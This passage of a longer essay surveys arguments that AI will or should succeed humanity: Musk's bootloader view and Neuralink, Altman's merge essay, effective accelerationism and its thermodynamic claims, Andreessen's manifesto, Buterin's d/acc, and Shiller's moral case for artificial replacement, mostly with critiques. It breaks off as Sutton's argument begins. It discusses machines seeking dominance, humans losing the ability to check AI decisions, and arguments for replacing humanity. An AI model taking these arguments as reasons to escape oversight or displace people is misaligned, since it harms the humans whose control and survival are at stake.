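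Bostrom argued that our fate would come to depend on the machines, as the fate of gorillas now depends on us, and that catastrophe was likely unless people planned carefully beforehand. He wrote the book to persuade them to plan. In his post, Musk mentioned only the likelihood and left out the condition about planning.

By 2018 Elon Musk no longer said he hoped that humans were more than a bootloader for AI. "We are the biological bootloader for AI, effectively," he said on Joe Rogan's podcast that September, in remarks collected on the website organism.earth. He described Google and its users as one "giant cybernetic collective", in which people program the AI by asking it questions. On this view, everyone who uses a search engine is helping to create humanity's successor, not just the engineers. At a conference in Shanghai in August 2019, he explained the metaphor by saying that silicon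 circuits couldn't have evolved by themselves, so something biological had to make them. That is true, but bicycles also needed a biological maker, and it doesn't follow that humanity exists to produce them. Musk's argument covers what superintelligence would need in order to start, but not whether humans have anything to do afterwards.

Musk's answer to the forecast was Neuralink, a company he founded in 2016 to connect brains to computers. In his 2018 interview with Axios he gave his own version of the gorilla comparison. When humans became much cleverer than other primates, they pushed the others into small habitats and zoos, and machines might do the same to us. His case for the implant goes roughly like this:

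1. Digital intelligence will exceed ours by a wide margin.
2. Our phones and computers already work as an extra layer of our minds, but we exchange information with them slowly, mostly with our thumbs.
3. A chip with tiny wires in the brain would remove the delay, so that AI would become part of the person who uses it.
4. If anyone who wants this can have it, governments and large corporations won't have a monopoly on superintelligence, and the future will be "the sum of human will".

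The last step depends on who runs the AI that people are connected to. If a company trains it, updates it and can switch it off, putting the connection inside people's heads gives the company more power over them. Billions of people also want incompatible things, so adding up their wishes doesn't produce a plan.

Musk thought in 2018 that the technology was about a decade away. In July 2019 Neuralink presented a system with 3,072 electrodes, and Musk said that even a benign AI would leave humans behind without an implant. The company's first patient, a paralysed man, received an implant in January 2024 and used it to move a cursor and play chess. This helped him, and helping people with spinal injuries was always one of Musk's stated aims, but it is far from making a superintelligence part of someone's mind.

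### Altman's case for the merge

Altman set out a more general argument in his 2017 essay. Put in order, with an unstated step supplied, it runs:

1. Unless we destroy ourselves first, we will build machines cleverer than we are.
2. Those machines will be like another species, and they will want to be dominant, as we do.
3. Two species that want the same thing, when only one can have it, will come into conflict.
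4. Humans would probably lose. (Altman leaves this unstated.)
5. If humans and machines were one team whose members cared about one another, they wouldn't come into conflict.
6. So a merge is probably our best case.

Altman supports the forecast by observing that hardware and the number of people working on AI are both growing exponentially, and he warns that "double exponential functions get away from you fast". But multiplying two exponentials gives a faster exponential, not a double exponential. If hardware and the number of researchers each double every two years, their product doubles every year. In a true double exponential, the doubling time keeps shrinking. The mistake doesn't refute the forecast, since ordinary exponential growth is fast enough to be alarming.

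He never explains why machines would want to be dominant. Omohundro's argument could supply a reason, because a machine with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources, including those people use. But the conflict would then come from the machine's goals, which wiring it to a brain wouldn't change.

The step about the team has a similar problem. Humans are already one species and still fight wars, and cancer is a conflict inside a single body. Altman's team avoids conflict because its members care about one another. If engineers could make machines care about people, the two could live peacefully without merging. Merging with machines that didn't care about people would be a strange way to protect ourselves.

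Altman says the merge of humans and machines has already begun, because phones tell us what to do and social media feeds determine how we feel. He admits that he became "extremely addicted" to the internet and had to make a real effort to resist it. The feeds worked as their creators intended, against his wishes. If this was an early merge, it gave the feeds' owners more power over him.

### If the machine part keeps improving

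Suppose the engineers succeed, and each person has an implant with as much processing power as the brain. If the implant doubles in power every year while the brain stays the same, the brain supplies about a thousandth of the combined processing power after ten years and about a millionth after twenty. De Garis's hand-held artilect is about 80 doublings more powerful than a brain, so a Cyborg who owned one would be almost entirely artilect, as his Terrans feared.

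A small part can still be in charge. Musk made this point about the brain, saying that the cortex, which does most of our thinking, mainly works to satisfy the limbic system, which produces our emotions and drives. So a clever system can serve a simpler one, and AI might serve both as a third layer.

It is a good reply, but the cortex and the limbic system evolved together and die together, so neither would benefit much from the loss of the other, whereas an AI could run without the brain it was attached to. The cortex also sometimes overrides the limbic system, as when people go on diets or hunger strikes.

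The captain also stays in charge because she can tell whether the ship is going the right way. Suppose a person can check 100 of her implant's decisions a day. If it makes 1,000, she checks a tenth of them. If that number doubles ten times, it makes about a million, and she checks one in ten thousand. She then has to trust the implant to pick out the decisions that matter and explain them honestly. A faster connection doesn't help, because she can only understand what she is told so quickly. If the implant deserves that trust, the same system could serve her just as faithfully from a computer on her desk.

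Competition makes this worse, because a merged mind that waits for its human part to agree is slower than a machine without one and, for the reasons Land gave, would tend to lose to it. Moving the human part into a computer could speed it up. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and *The Nation* reports that he signed up with Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains for that purpose. But to keep up with the machines, an upload would have to change, as Moravec's did, until little of the original person was left.

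Merging might let people share the benefits of AI more widely, and it could help for a while if machines stopped improving at a level not far above ours. But it wouldn't protect people from machines that keep improving and don't care about them. Altman ends his essay by calling for worldwide coordination. If governments could coordinate well enough to stop anyone from running a superintelligence that wasn't merged with a human, they could probably also agree not to build one yet.

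### A church for the successor

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who helped start Google's self-driving car project, wanted people to be on good terms with the machines but didn't insist on joining them. In 2015 he founded a church in California called Way of the Future, whose stated purpose was to develop and worship a "Godhead based on artificial intelligence". It resembled the scientists' religion that de Garis had imagined for his Cosmists. Levandowski told *Wired* in 2017 that control of the planet would pass from humans to something smarter, and that he wanted the transition to be peaceful. He hoped the machine would look after humans as its "beloved elders".

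Levandowski didn't explain why a machine would care whether anyone had worshipped it. Musk responded on Twitter that Levandowski was among the people who should never be allowed to develop digital superintelligence. Levandowski closed the church at the end of 2020 and gave its money, roughly $175,000, to a civil rights fund. He revived the church in 2023.

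## Effective accelerationism, 2022 to 2024

In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos, after the founder of Amazon, announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Several users asked what that was, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The name is a play on effective altruism, whose followers try to find how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of them had come to think that advanced AI might kill everyone.

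The public learned only at the end of 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of a live audio chat, he recalls meeting another anonymous user, bayeslord, in earlier chats where people would "talk about the meaning of life and where this is all going". They bonded by making fun of effective altruists, AI safety and what Verdon called the "hallmonitor complex", the urge to control other people's lives.

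### The argument from physics

In July 2022 Verdon and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of hastily written points that became the movement's main text. The list starts from free energy, meaning energy that can do useful work, such as that in sunlight or sugar. When something uses free energy, most of it ends up as heat too spread out to do much more work. Physicists call this dissipation, and entropy measures how spread out the energy has become.

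Verdon and bayeslord claim that matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture and dissipate more free energy, and that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which this has happened. They think life is one such form and replicates because more copies dissipate more energy. Intelligence speeds up the capture and dissipation of energy, because an animal that can work out where the food is doesn't have to wait thousands of generations for evolution to lead its descendants there.

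They then apply this to companies and states, which they call "meta-organisms" because each consists of many people. In a market, meta-organisms compete for resources, which go to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. They conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to Land, and that people should help it speed up. They call this following the "will of the universe".

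Verdon and bayeslord give humans no special place in this plan, writing that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They expect that consciousness will have to move into something non-biological to reach the stars, and recommend working directly on the technology for moving it.

Verdon and bayeslord draw on biology to argue against regulation. The geneticist Ronald Fisher proved that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster the more its members differ in fitness. Suppose half the bacteria in a dish leave one descendant each and the other half leave three, so the average is two. In the next generation the faster type makes up three-quarters of the population, and the average rises to 2.5. If every bacterium had left two, the average would have stayed at two. Verdon and bayeslord infer that an economy in which firms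 try many different things will improve faster than one in which regulators make them all alike.

This is a good reason to let firms experiment when the damage from failure is limited. A firm that makes a bad product goes bankrupt, and its rivals learn from the mistake. But selection can't improve anything if one experiment kills everyone, which is what opponents of e/acc fear from AI. Verdon and bayeslord also argue that regulators understand the economy too poorly to steer it. They are largely right, but governments can prevent a specific harm without understanding the whole economy, as they did when they banned leaded petrol.

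### England's inequality

The physics comes from Jeremy England, who was then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived an inequality for a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a constant temperature:

β⟨*Q*⟩ + ln[π(II→I)/π(I→II)] + Δ*S* ≥ 0

Suppose the system is a sealed flask of broth. In state I it contains one bacterium, and in state II it contains two. *E. coli* can divide in about twenty minutes, so we wait that long before looking again.

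- ⟨*Q*⟩ is the average heat that the flask gives off as it goes from state I to state II.
- β is 1 divided by the temperature, in units that make β⟨*Q*⟩ the entropy this heat adds to the surroundings.
- π(I→II) is the probability that a flask that starts in state I is in state II twenty minutes later.
- π(II→I) is the probability that a flask in state II is back in state I after another twenty minutes, because one bacterium has turned back into broth. This is absurdly small but not zero.
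- Δ*S* is the change in entropy inside the flask.

The heat term and Δ*S* add up to the total entropy the process produces, so the inequality means that this total must be at least ln[π(I→II)/π(II→I)]. If a process is 1,000 times as likely to go forwards as backwards, it must produce at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units of entropy. If the two directions are equally likely, the logarithm is zero and the inequality reduces to the ordinary second law of thermodynamics, that total entropy doesn't fall on average. England's inequality is therefore a stricter version of the second law for processes that are hard to undo. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle derived the relation differently and judged that it rested on serious physical ideas (Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*).

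England then considered a replicator that copies itself at rate *g* and decays at rate δ. He reasoned that it must produce at least ln(*g*/δ) units of entropy for each copy. So if two replicators are equally durable and equally organised, the one that gives off more heat *can* grow faster. He estimated that *E. coli* gives off less than six times the minimum heat, while his 2012 draft had put it at less than three times. But he added that thermodynamics might allow *E. coli* to grow much faster on the same heat, and that the real limits probably come from things like how quickly a cell can build proteins.

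England's result doesn't particularly favour sophisticated replicators either, because a replicator can also lower the minimum heat it must give off by falling apart sooner. England compared RNA, which has a half-life of about four years in water, with DNA, which has a half-life of about 30 million years. To double in an hour, RNA would have to give off at least 7 kilocalories per mole and DNA at least 16. The reaction he was studying gives off about 10, which is enough for RNA but not for the more durable DNA.

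Later work has weakened the result about growth and decay. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general inequality but argues that it sets no universal limit on how fast replicators grow. England's δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into the exact ingredients it came from. Thermodynamics links the rate of every reaction to the rate of its reverse. If copies mostly disappeared by turning back into their ingredients, new ones would mostly form spontaneously from those ingredients instead of through replication.

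Real bacteria die in other ways and leave different waste, so their death rate has no fixed relation to the heat they give off when they divide. Kolchinsky puts the death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into England's formula. The formula then gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division, which is too low to be useful, since England's own figures imply that the cell produces about 330 billion.

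### A minimum is not a push

Even a universal minimum wouldn't be enough for e/acc, because knowing the least that a process requires doesn't show whether it will happen. Verdon and bayeslord need a law about which futures are likely, and for that they rely on dissipative adaptation, which England developed after 2013.

England compared two possible outcomes for a system that receives energy from outside, as a pond receives sunlight. He found that, other things being equal, the system is more likely to reach the outcome that involves more dissipation along the way. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, checks the derivation and finds no mistake. But other things are rarely equal, and the likelihood of each outcome also depends on its internal energy and how easily it could reverse. Nobody can calculate these for anything as complicated as a planet.

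The essay gives the example of Mercury, which receives roughly as much total sunlight as Earth and turns it into heat without any life. Dark soil turns sunlight into heat about as well as a tree does. A reader's comment under the essay quotes England's 2015 warning that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards", and that we can't generally assume dissipation will increase over time.

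A wildfire poses an even simpler problem for e/acc, because it can dissipate in an afternoon the energy that a forest took a century to store, yet nobody thinks it is a higher form of life than the forest. A supporter could reply that a civilisation dissipates more in the long run because it keeps finding new fuel, whereas fires burn out. That may be true, but England's result doesn't imply that the biggest long-run dissipator wins. If it did, we should expect black holes to win. By the essay's calculation, dropping broth into any realistic black hole made from a collapsed star produces more entropy than bacteria could ever produce by feeding on the broth. Nobody in e/acc wants to drop the Earth into a black hole, which suggests that they value something other than entropy.

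### Why help the universe?

A physical tendency towards more intelligence, even if it existed, would not by itself be a reason to support acceleration. The LessWrong essay gives the example of a person thrown out of an aeroplane, who can't choose whether to obey gravity. A tendency that strong wouldn't need a movement to help it. If regulators can stop it, then people have a choice, and they need a reason to choose acceleration. Being natural isn't reason enough, since high infant mortality was also natural for most of human history, and parents were right to resist it.

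A critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that supporters answer this objection by insisting that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. In one sense everybody does eventually lose to the second law of thermodynamics, but we still use refrigerators, and the smallest stars will shine for trillions of years, so there is plenty of time to do what we want first.

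Verdon would have a better reply if he stopped deriving values from physics. He could say that consciousness is valuable, that more of it is better, and that physics only helps us work out how to get more. He already seems to believe something like this. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports him as saying that a world with less consciousness would be worth less, and uses this to defend him against the charge that he wouldn't mind a murderous AI. Many people would accept at least part of this premise.

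But then it matters a great deal whether the machines would be conscious. Verdon and bayeslord assume that consciousness appears once intelligence is great enough, and that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. They give no evidence for either assumption. Chess programs have been beating the best human players since the 1990s, presumably without being conscious. If unconscious machines can also run companies and armies better than we can, competition could produce a powerful civilisation in which nobody is conscious.

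Verdon and bayeslord also compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They argue that we wouldn't exist if our ancestors had been afraid of evolutionary forks. But when the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, both lines continued, so someone can welcome a new branch and still object if it ends the old one.

Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) argues that if we take AI seriously, the aim of e/acc is "to accelerate the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". This goes further than the founding text, which doesn't say what should happen to biological humans. A movement with no allegiance to biological humans doesn't necessarily want them to go extinct, but they still have good reason to worry about it.

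The commenter who defended Verdon thinks the real disagreement is about whether markets make AI safe. On this view, companies will build machines that behave well because customers won't buy machines that don't. Pressure from customers works quite well against harms that they notice and can blame on the seller. It works less well when the harm falls on somebody else, as when a factory pollutes a river, and it would stop working if machines no longer needed human customers.

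Most supporters may not care about any of this. One participant in *What is up with e/acc*, a LessWrong discussion, describes most of them as apolitical people who like new technology, expect it to improve everyone's lives, and see banning AI as like banning penicillin. Another participant doubts this, saying that many supporters, or at least Verdon, are more interested in AI as humanity's successor. The penicillin comparison is a much better argument than the one from thermodynamics, though AI, unlike penicillin, could make plans.

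### Measuring civilisation in watts

Verdon likes to talk about climbing the Kardashev scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 as a way to classify alien civilisations by how much power they use. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later turned it into a continuous scale, where *P* is power in watts:

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6)/10

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that is 13.3, so *K* is (13.3 − 6)/10, or about 0.73. A Type I civilisation has *K* = 1, which requires 10¹⁶ watts, 500 times what we use now. If power use grew by 2 per cent a year, we would reach that in a little over 300 years. Type II requires ten billion times as much power as Type I, about a quarter of the Sun's output.

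Energy use is a fair guide to how well people live in poor countries, where more energy means refrigerated vaccines and light to read by. It is a worse guide once people have these things. If everyone replaced their old light bulbs with LEDs, which give the same light for about a sixth of the power, our place on the scale would fall slightly, although nobody would be worse off. One reader of the LessWrong essay recalls that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra complained about managers who judged programmers by how many lines of code they produced. Dijkstra thought managers should count the lines as spent, and we should probably count energy the same way.

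### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen co-founded Netscape, which made an early web browser, and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He joined Verdon and bayeslord for the audio chat in March 2023. On 16 October that year he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which is about 5,200 words long. A wiki entry titled *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* counts about 108 statements in 15 parts, most of them assertions with very little argument. Instead of citing sources, Andreessen lists 56 "patron saints" and tells people to read their work. The list is alphabetical, and the Twitter handles of Beff Jezos and bayeslord come first because they begin with a symbol. It also includes Land, Kurzweil and Adam Smith.

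Andreessen wants the techno-capital machine to accelerate forever but, unlike Land, doesn't expect it to leave humans behind. He says that we are and always will be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". This is almost the opposite of having no allegiance to biology, and he doesn't explain how he reconciles it with the views of the people he calls saints.

His essay "Why AI Will Save the World", published that June, contains a possible explanation. It argues that AI is mathematics that humans own and control, and that it won't want to kill people because it isn't alive and evolution hasn't prepared it to fight for survival. Verdon and bayeslord say that evolution applies to everything that competes for energy, including companies and machines. If they are right, Andreessen's reason for expecting humans to stay in charge is wrong. The argument for a non-biological successor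 fails if AI is just a very good tool, as he believes. The manifesto endorses both views without resolving the conflict.

Mother Jones describes e/acc supporters as believing that it is morally good to speed up innovation for profit. In his manifesto, Andreessen supports this view by citing the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations in the second half of the twentieth century. The rest went to everyone else, mostly through lower prices, so Andreessen calls innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic". The estimate doesn't show who would benefit if machines did the work.

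Andreessen also claims that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and that deaths which AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". If AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a year's delay would result in 6 million deaths. But if researchers used that year to reduce the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, the delay would save 8 million lives on average. Whether a delay saves lives overall therefore depends on how large the risk is and whether the delay reduces it, and calling the deaths murder doesn't help settle either question.

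Andreessen is even more ambitious about energy than Verdon. He proposes to raise everyone to American levels of energy use and then multiply that by 1,000. An American uses about 10 kilowatts, so 8 billion people would use 8 × 10¹⁶ watts, which takes *K* to about 1.09. The Earth absorbs about 12 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight. If reactors on the ground supplied the new energy, their waste heat would be two-thirds of that amount, and the oceans would become dangerously hot. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023) reports that he also imagines 50 billion people and the settlement of other planets. If each person used 1,000 times as much energy as an American does now, most of the 50 billion would have to live away from Earth.

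Andreessen says that techno-optimism is not a political philosophy and that he isn't a utopian. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disagrees. Meyer seems right about the politics. The manifesto's section on "the enemy" includes central planning, sustainability, technology ethics and the precautionary principle (the idea that a new technology should be shown to be safe before people use it). It is hard to see how opposing these could be non-political.

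### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in a November 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology has made life enormously better and that delay usually does more harm than people realise. Andreessen's manifesto calls humans the apex predator, but Buterin thought AI might become "the new apex species on the planet" because, unlike earlier inventions, it is a new kind of mind.

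Buterin proposed d/acc, where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted people to accelerate technologies that make defence easier than attack. He gave the example of Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade and have helped its people govern themselves in small communities, and suggested that good defensive technology might bring similar benefits to everyone.

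He had four kinds of defence in mind. Better air filters, vaccines and early detection of new viruses would protect people from pandemics, and sturdier local supplies of power and food would protect them from war and disaster. Secure software and cryptography would protect against hackers. To counter misinformation, he liked systems such as Community Notes, which lets Twitter users add corrections to misleading posts. A correction appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. All of these defences would be worth having even if superintelligence never arrived.

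Defence and attack aren't always easy to tell apart, though. A program that finds security holes helps whoever runs it first, whether that is the computer's owner or an intruder. Research on how viruses spread helps vaccine designers, but it could also help someone trying to start a pandemic. Buterin's approach works best for things like air filters, which are almost useless as weapons.

Buterin's defensive accelerationism also doesn't deal with a machine that is far cleverer than everyone defending against it. Buterin knew this, and worried that even a kind superintelligence would keep humans as pets. He suggested that the most natural way for people to retain real power in a world with superintelligence is to merge with it, first through brain–computer interfaces and perhaps later through uploading. So the main alternative to e/acc leads back to merging with machines, and the human part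 of the merger may soon contribute very little.

In January 2025 Buterin added a plan for buying time. He preferred to start by making those who use, deploy or develop AI liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, governments could require weekly permission from three international bodies for large AI chips to keep running. In an emergency the bodies could withhold permission and cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This would involve far more intervention than letting markets adapt by themselves, and would create the sort of central control that Buterin usually distrusts, which is presumably why he wanted three bodies to have to agree.

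### From anonymous jokes to a chip company

During 2023 some powerful people showed an interest in e/acc. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put the label in his Twitter profile. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a blog post by a writer from the older accelerationist scene, quotes Tan's reply to a critic: "I am a moderate Democrat and centrist and e/acc is nonpartisan." Tan said the movement wanted as much abundance for humans as possible. The blogger found this very funny, because he had considered e/acc a "centrist accelerationism" from the start. Tan's version has little in common with Land's, or with the founding text's lack of enthusiasm for biology.

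Altman made a smaller gesture, telling Beff Jezos on Twitter, "you cannot outaccelerate me". This was a joke, and it is weak evidence that he accepted the movement's thermodynamic claims. In May 2023 he also signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within a week. Some commentators described the dispute as one between effective altruists and accelerationists, according to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. The board's public explanation, that he hadn't been consistently candid with it, has no obvious connection to either philosophy. Their account made e/acc look much more important inside AI companies than anyone had shown it to be.

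On 1 December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Verdon was Jezos, after comparing recordings of their voices. The Jezos account had about 67,000 followers at the time, according to Studio Dirt. Supporters complained that the magazine had invaded his privacy, while *Forbes* thought the public should know who was behind an influential movement. Verdon began giving interviews under his own name, including *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (Adams and Hoffman, 2024). He also appeared on the podcast of the investor Joe Lonsdale, who presents e/acc as an antidote to decades of gloomy science fiction.

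By then Verdon was running Extropic, a chip company he had started in 2022. Its name recalls the extropians. A veteran of their mailing lists writes in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that e/acc is really about everything the extropians used to discuss there. Engineers of ordinary chips try to suppress the random jitter that heat causes in electrical signals. Extropic's chips use this jitter to produce the random samples that some AI programs need in large numbers.

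In October 2025 the company presented prototype hardware and a simulation in which its design matched a graphics chip on a simple image test while using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. A simulation of a simple test is weak evidence about large AI systems. If the chips work at scale, they will dissipate far less energy for the same amount of computing, although people may respond by doing far more computing.

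E/acc never had members or officers, so its support by 2026 is hard to measure. In May 2025, Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* was still criticizing the movement's leaders for presenting a political choice as humanity's destiny. On 1 January 2026, Andreessen's firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode about growth and abundance. That simpler message seems to have lasted better than e/acc's thermodynamic arguments. By then the firm was also spending heavily on lobbying.

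## The moral case for replacing humanity, and its critics

A few philosophers and computer scientists defend replacing humanity on moral grounds, without relying on Land's theory of capital or Verdon's thermodynamics. They mostly start from the ordinary belief that it is good when lives go well, and argue that machines could one day have better lives than ours. That belief is much easier to accept than a "will of the universe", so their conclusion is harder to dismiss.

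### Better lives for other beings

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), makes the case most carefully. Put in order, it runs:

1. We will be able to build minds with every morally relevant feature of our own, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out our defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires we can't satisfy. Evolution gave us traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made them happy.
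3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would support better lives if we spent them on artificial beings.
5. So once we can build such beings, we should arrange our own extinction and leave them the resources.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. People would have artificial children instead of human ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He claims that this would be the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, but not that anyone has a duty to do it or that governments should stop people having babies.

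He supports the third step with the example of climate change. It seems wrong to enrich ourselves by leaving our descendants a much hotter planet. But climate policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, so after a century or two a different policy would have produced different people. Those who suffer in the hotter world would never have existed in the cooler one, so the policy hasn't made them worse off. Parfit called this the nonidentity problem. If the policy is still wrong, it must be because we produced a badly off population when we could have had a better-off one. Shiller argues that we then have just as much reason to choose an even better-off population over an ordinary one.

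This is a good reply to people who think we must avoid harming the future but needn't improve it. It doesn't show that we should choose our successors by ranking the candidates. A woman ought to leave her grandchildren clean rivers, but she isn't obliged to forgo grandchildren so that somebody happier can have the rivers. Shiller also appeals to the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who argued that parents who can choose between possible children should pick the one likely to have the best life, but those parents will have a child of their own whichever they pick.

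Replacing humanity may also do significant harm to people already alive. In 2013 the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagined that everyone became infertile but nobody died early. He thought that most people would despair, because research, building and even art seem less worthwhile if nobody will be around afterwards. Danaher builds on this idea in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that our lives have more meaning if human-like lives continue after we die, and that robots could be among those lives. Having no human successors would then be less of a loss, provided that people saw the robots as carrying on what they cared about. But Danaher's argument only supports creating artificial offspring in addition to human ones.

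Shiller himself considers three objections. The first is that imperfections give life depth. He replies that designers could include whichever imperfections help, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us just the right amount of misery. He adds that nobody teaches children to manage money badly so that they will appreciate being solvent later. The second objection is that we could improve humans instead. He answers that building from scratch is probably easier and that human bodies would still use a lot of resources. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could be more varied, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

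With that last reply, Shiller almost gives up the case for extinction. If a small human population needs few resources, removing it would gain little. Artificial beings who could live anywhere in the solar system could even leave us the whole Earth, which intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Shiller's point about efficiency may show that machines should eventually outnumber us, but that wouldn't require our extinction.

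### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Earth can support either 10 billion humans in the next generation, each with a lifetime welfare of 70 units, or 100 billion AIs with 90 units each. The humans' welfare would total 700 billion units and the AIs' 9,000 billion, almost thirteen times as much. Total utilitarians, who want the largest sum of welfare no matter who has it, should prefer the AIs.

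There are also about 8 billion people alive now. If the AIs' builders kill them to make room, suppose each person loses 35 units, or 280 billion in total. If people instead live out their lives but have no children, suppose each loses 2 units to grief and loneliness, or 16 billion in total. The AIs' advantage of 8,300 billion units exceeds either loss, so a total utilitarian would accept either plan. That is a strong objection to total utilitarianism, since hardly anyone thinks killing everybody is acceptable if the replacements are numerous and happy.

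Most people think that existing people have claims on us that merely possible beings lack. One crude way to represent this is to count existing people's losses 100 times. The AIs might also not be conscious, in which case their lives would contain no welfare, so we should multiply their total welfare by the probability that they are conscious. The table gives the expected net gain from replacement in billions of units.

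| How replacement happens | AIs certainly conscious | 10% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more births, losses counted once | +8,284 | +184 | −266 |
| Killing, losses counted once | +8,020 | −80 | −530 |
| No more births, losses counted 100 times | +6,700 | −1,400 | −1,850 |
| Killing, losses counted 100 times | −19,700 | −27,800 | −28,250 |

If the AIs are certain to be conscious, a view that gives existing people strong claims rules out killing them but still favours letting humanity dwindle. If there is only a 5 per cent chance that the AIs are conscious, even a total utilitarian should reject replacement. She should favour it once the chance rises above about 8 per cent, or slightly higher if she counts the losses to people now alive.

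Someone who believes in rights wouldn't use a multiplier at all. On that view, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with his organs, or even fifty. The philosopher Jan Narveson went further in 1973, arguing that we should make people happy but have no reason to create more people because they would be happy. On his view, the AIs' happiness is no reason to create them, which leaves no case for even the gentle plan. Shiller could reply that Narveson's view makes it hard to explain what is wrong with leaving a ruined climate to future people who are unhappier than the different people who would otherwise have lived.

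The total utilitarian has a further difficulty when the numbers get very large. If the engineers can fit in 100 trillion AIs, she should give up every future human for a one in 10,000 chance that the AIs are conscious. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) discusses whether the combined interests of insects or AI systems might outweigh ours. By a common estimate there are ten quintillion insects, more than a billion for each person. If an insect's interests mattered even a billionth as much as a person's, the insects would already outweigh us. Very few people conclude that we should make way for them. That may be bias, but it may also be good evidence that adding up tiny chances and tiny interests gives the wrong answer.

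Even a total utilitarian has little reason to rush to replace humanity with machines. Human extinction is permanent, whereas a machine civilisation that would last a million years loses only one part in 10,000 of that time if it starts a century late. During that century, people might find out whether the machines feel anything.

### If the successor feels nothing

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an extremely advanced society of machines with no conscious beings in it, which he called a Disneyland without children. It would have factories, discoveries and perhaps something that looked like art, but nobody would enjoy any of it.

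Shiller assumes that we can create conscious machines. He briefly argues that if artificial neurons can do what real ones do, the resulting creatures would act as we do, and we would feel considerable pressure to think that they had experiences. But the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation alone may not be enough. He considers conscious AI unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. His argument therefore gives us reason to doubt the successors that companies are building now, but doesn't rule out every possible one. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a review in Meditations on Digital Minds, calls his article probably the most developed case for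 such a view, though the reviewer had previously thought the view poorly motivated.

We can't find out whether machines are conscious by asking them. A language model learns from vast amounts of writing in which people describe their feelings, so it would describe feelings convincingly whether or not it had any. Shiller accepts that it is "very reasonable" to think we can never know whether an artificial mind is conscious. If we replaced ourselves with machines that weren't conscious, no one would be left to discover the mistake.

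The philosopher Andreas Mogensen complicated this objection in an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, by arguing that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration. If he is right, we might owe something to a machine that has goals but no experiences, and the total utilitarian can't assume that its life is worth nothing. But owing something to a machine that exists doesn't by itself give us a reason to create more of them in place of people. Mogensen thinks we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

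Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wants more from a successor than consciousness. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he says he would be more willing to accept AIs that were clearly separate individuals and cared about art, science and philosophy. Machines may not have these traits automatically, however intelligent they become. Any machine will study physics if that helps it achieve its goals, but music may be an accident of how human brains work, and a machine that engineers had ruthlessly optimised for one goal might have no use for it.

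### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, who helped found the field in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error, has less to say about welfare. In a 2023 talk in Shanghai he quoted Moravec's advice to bow out. In 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-part argument:

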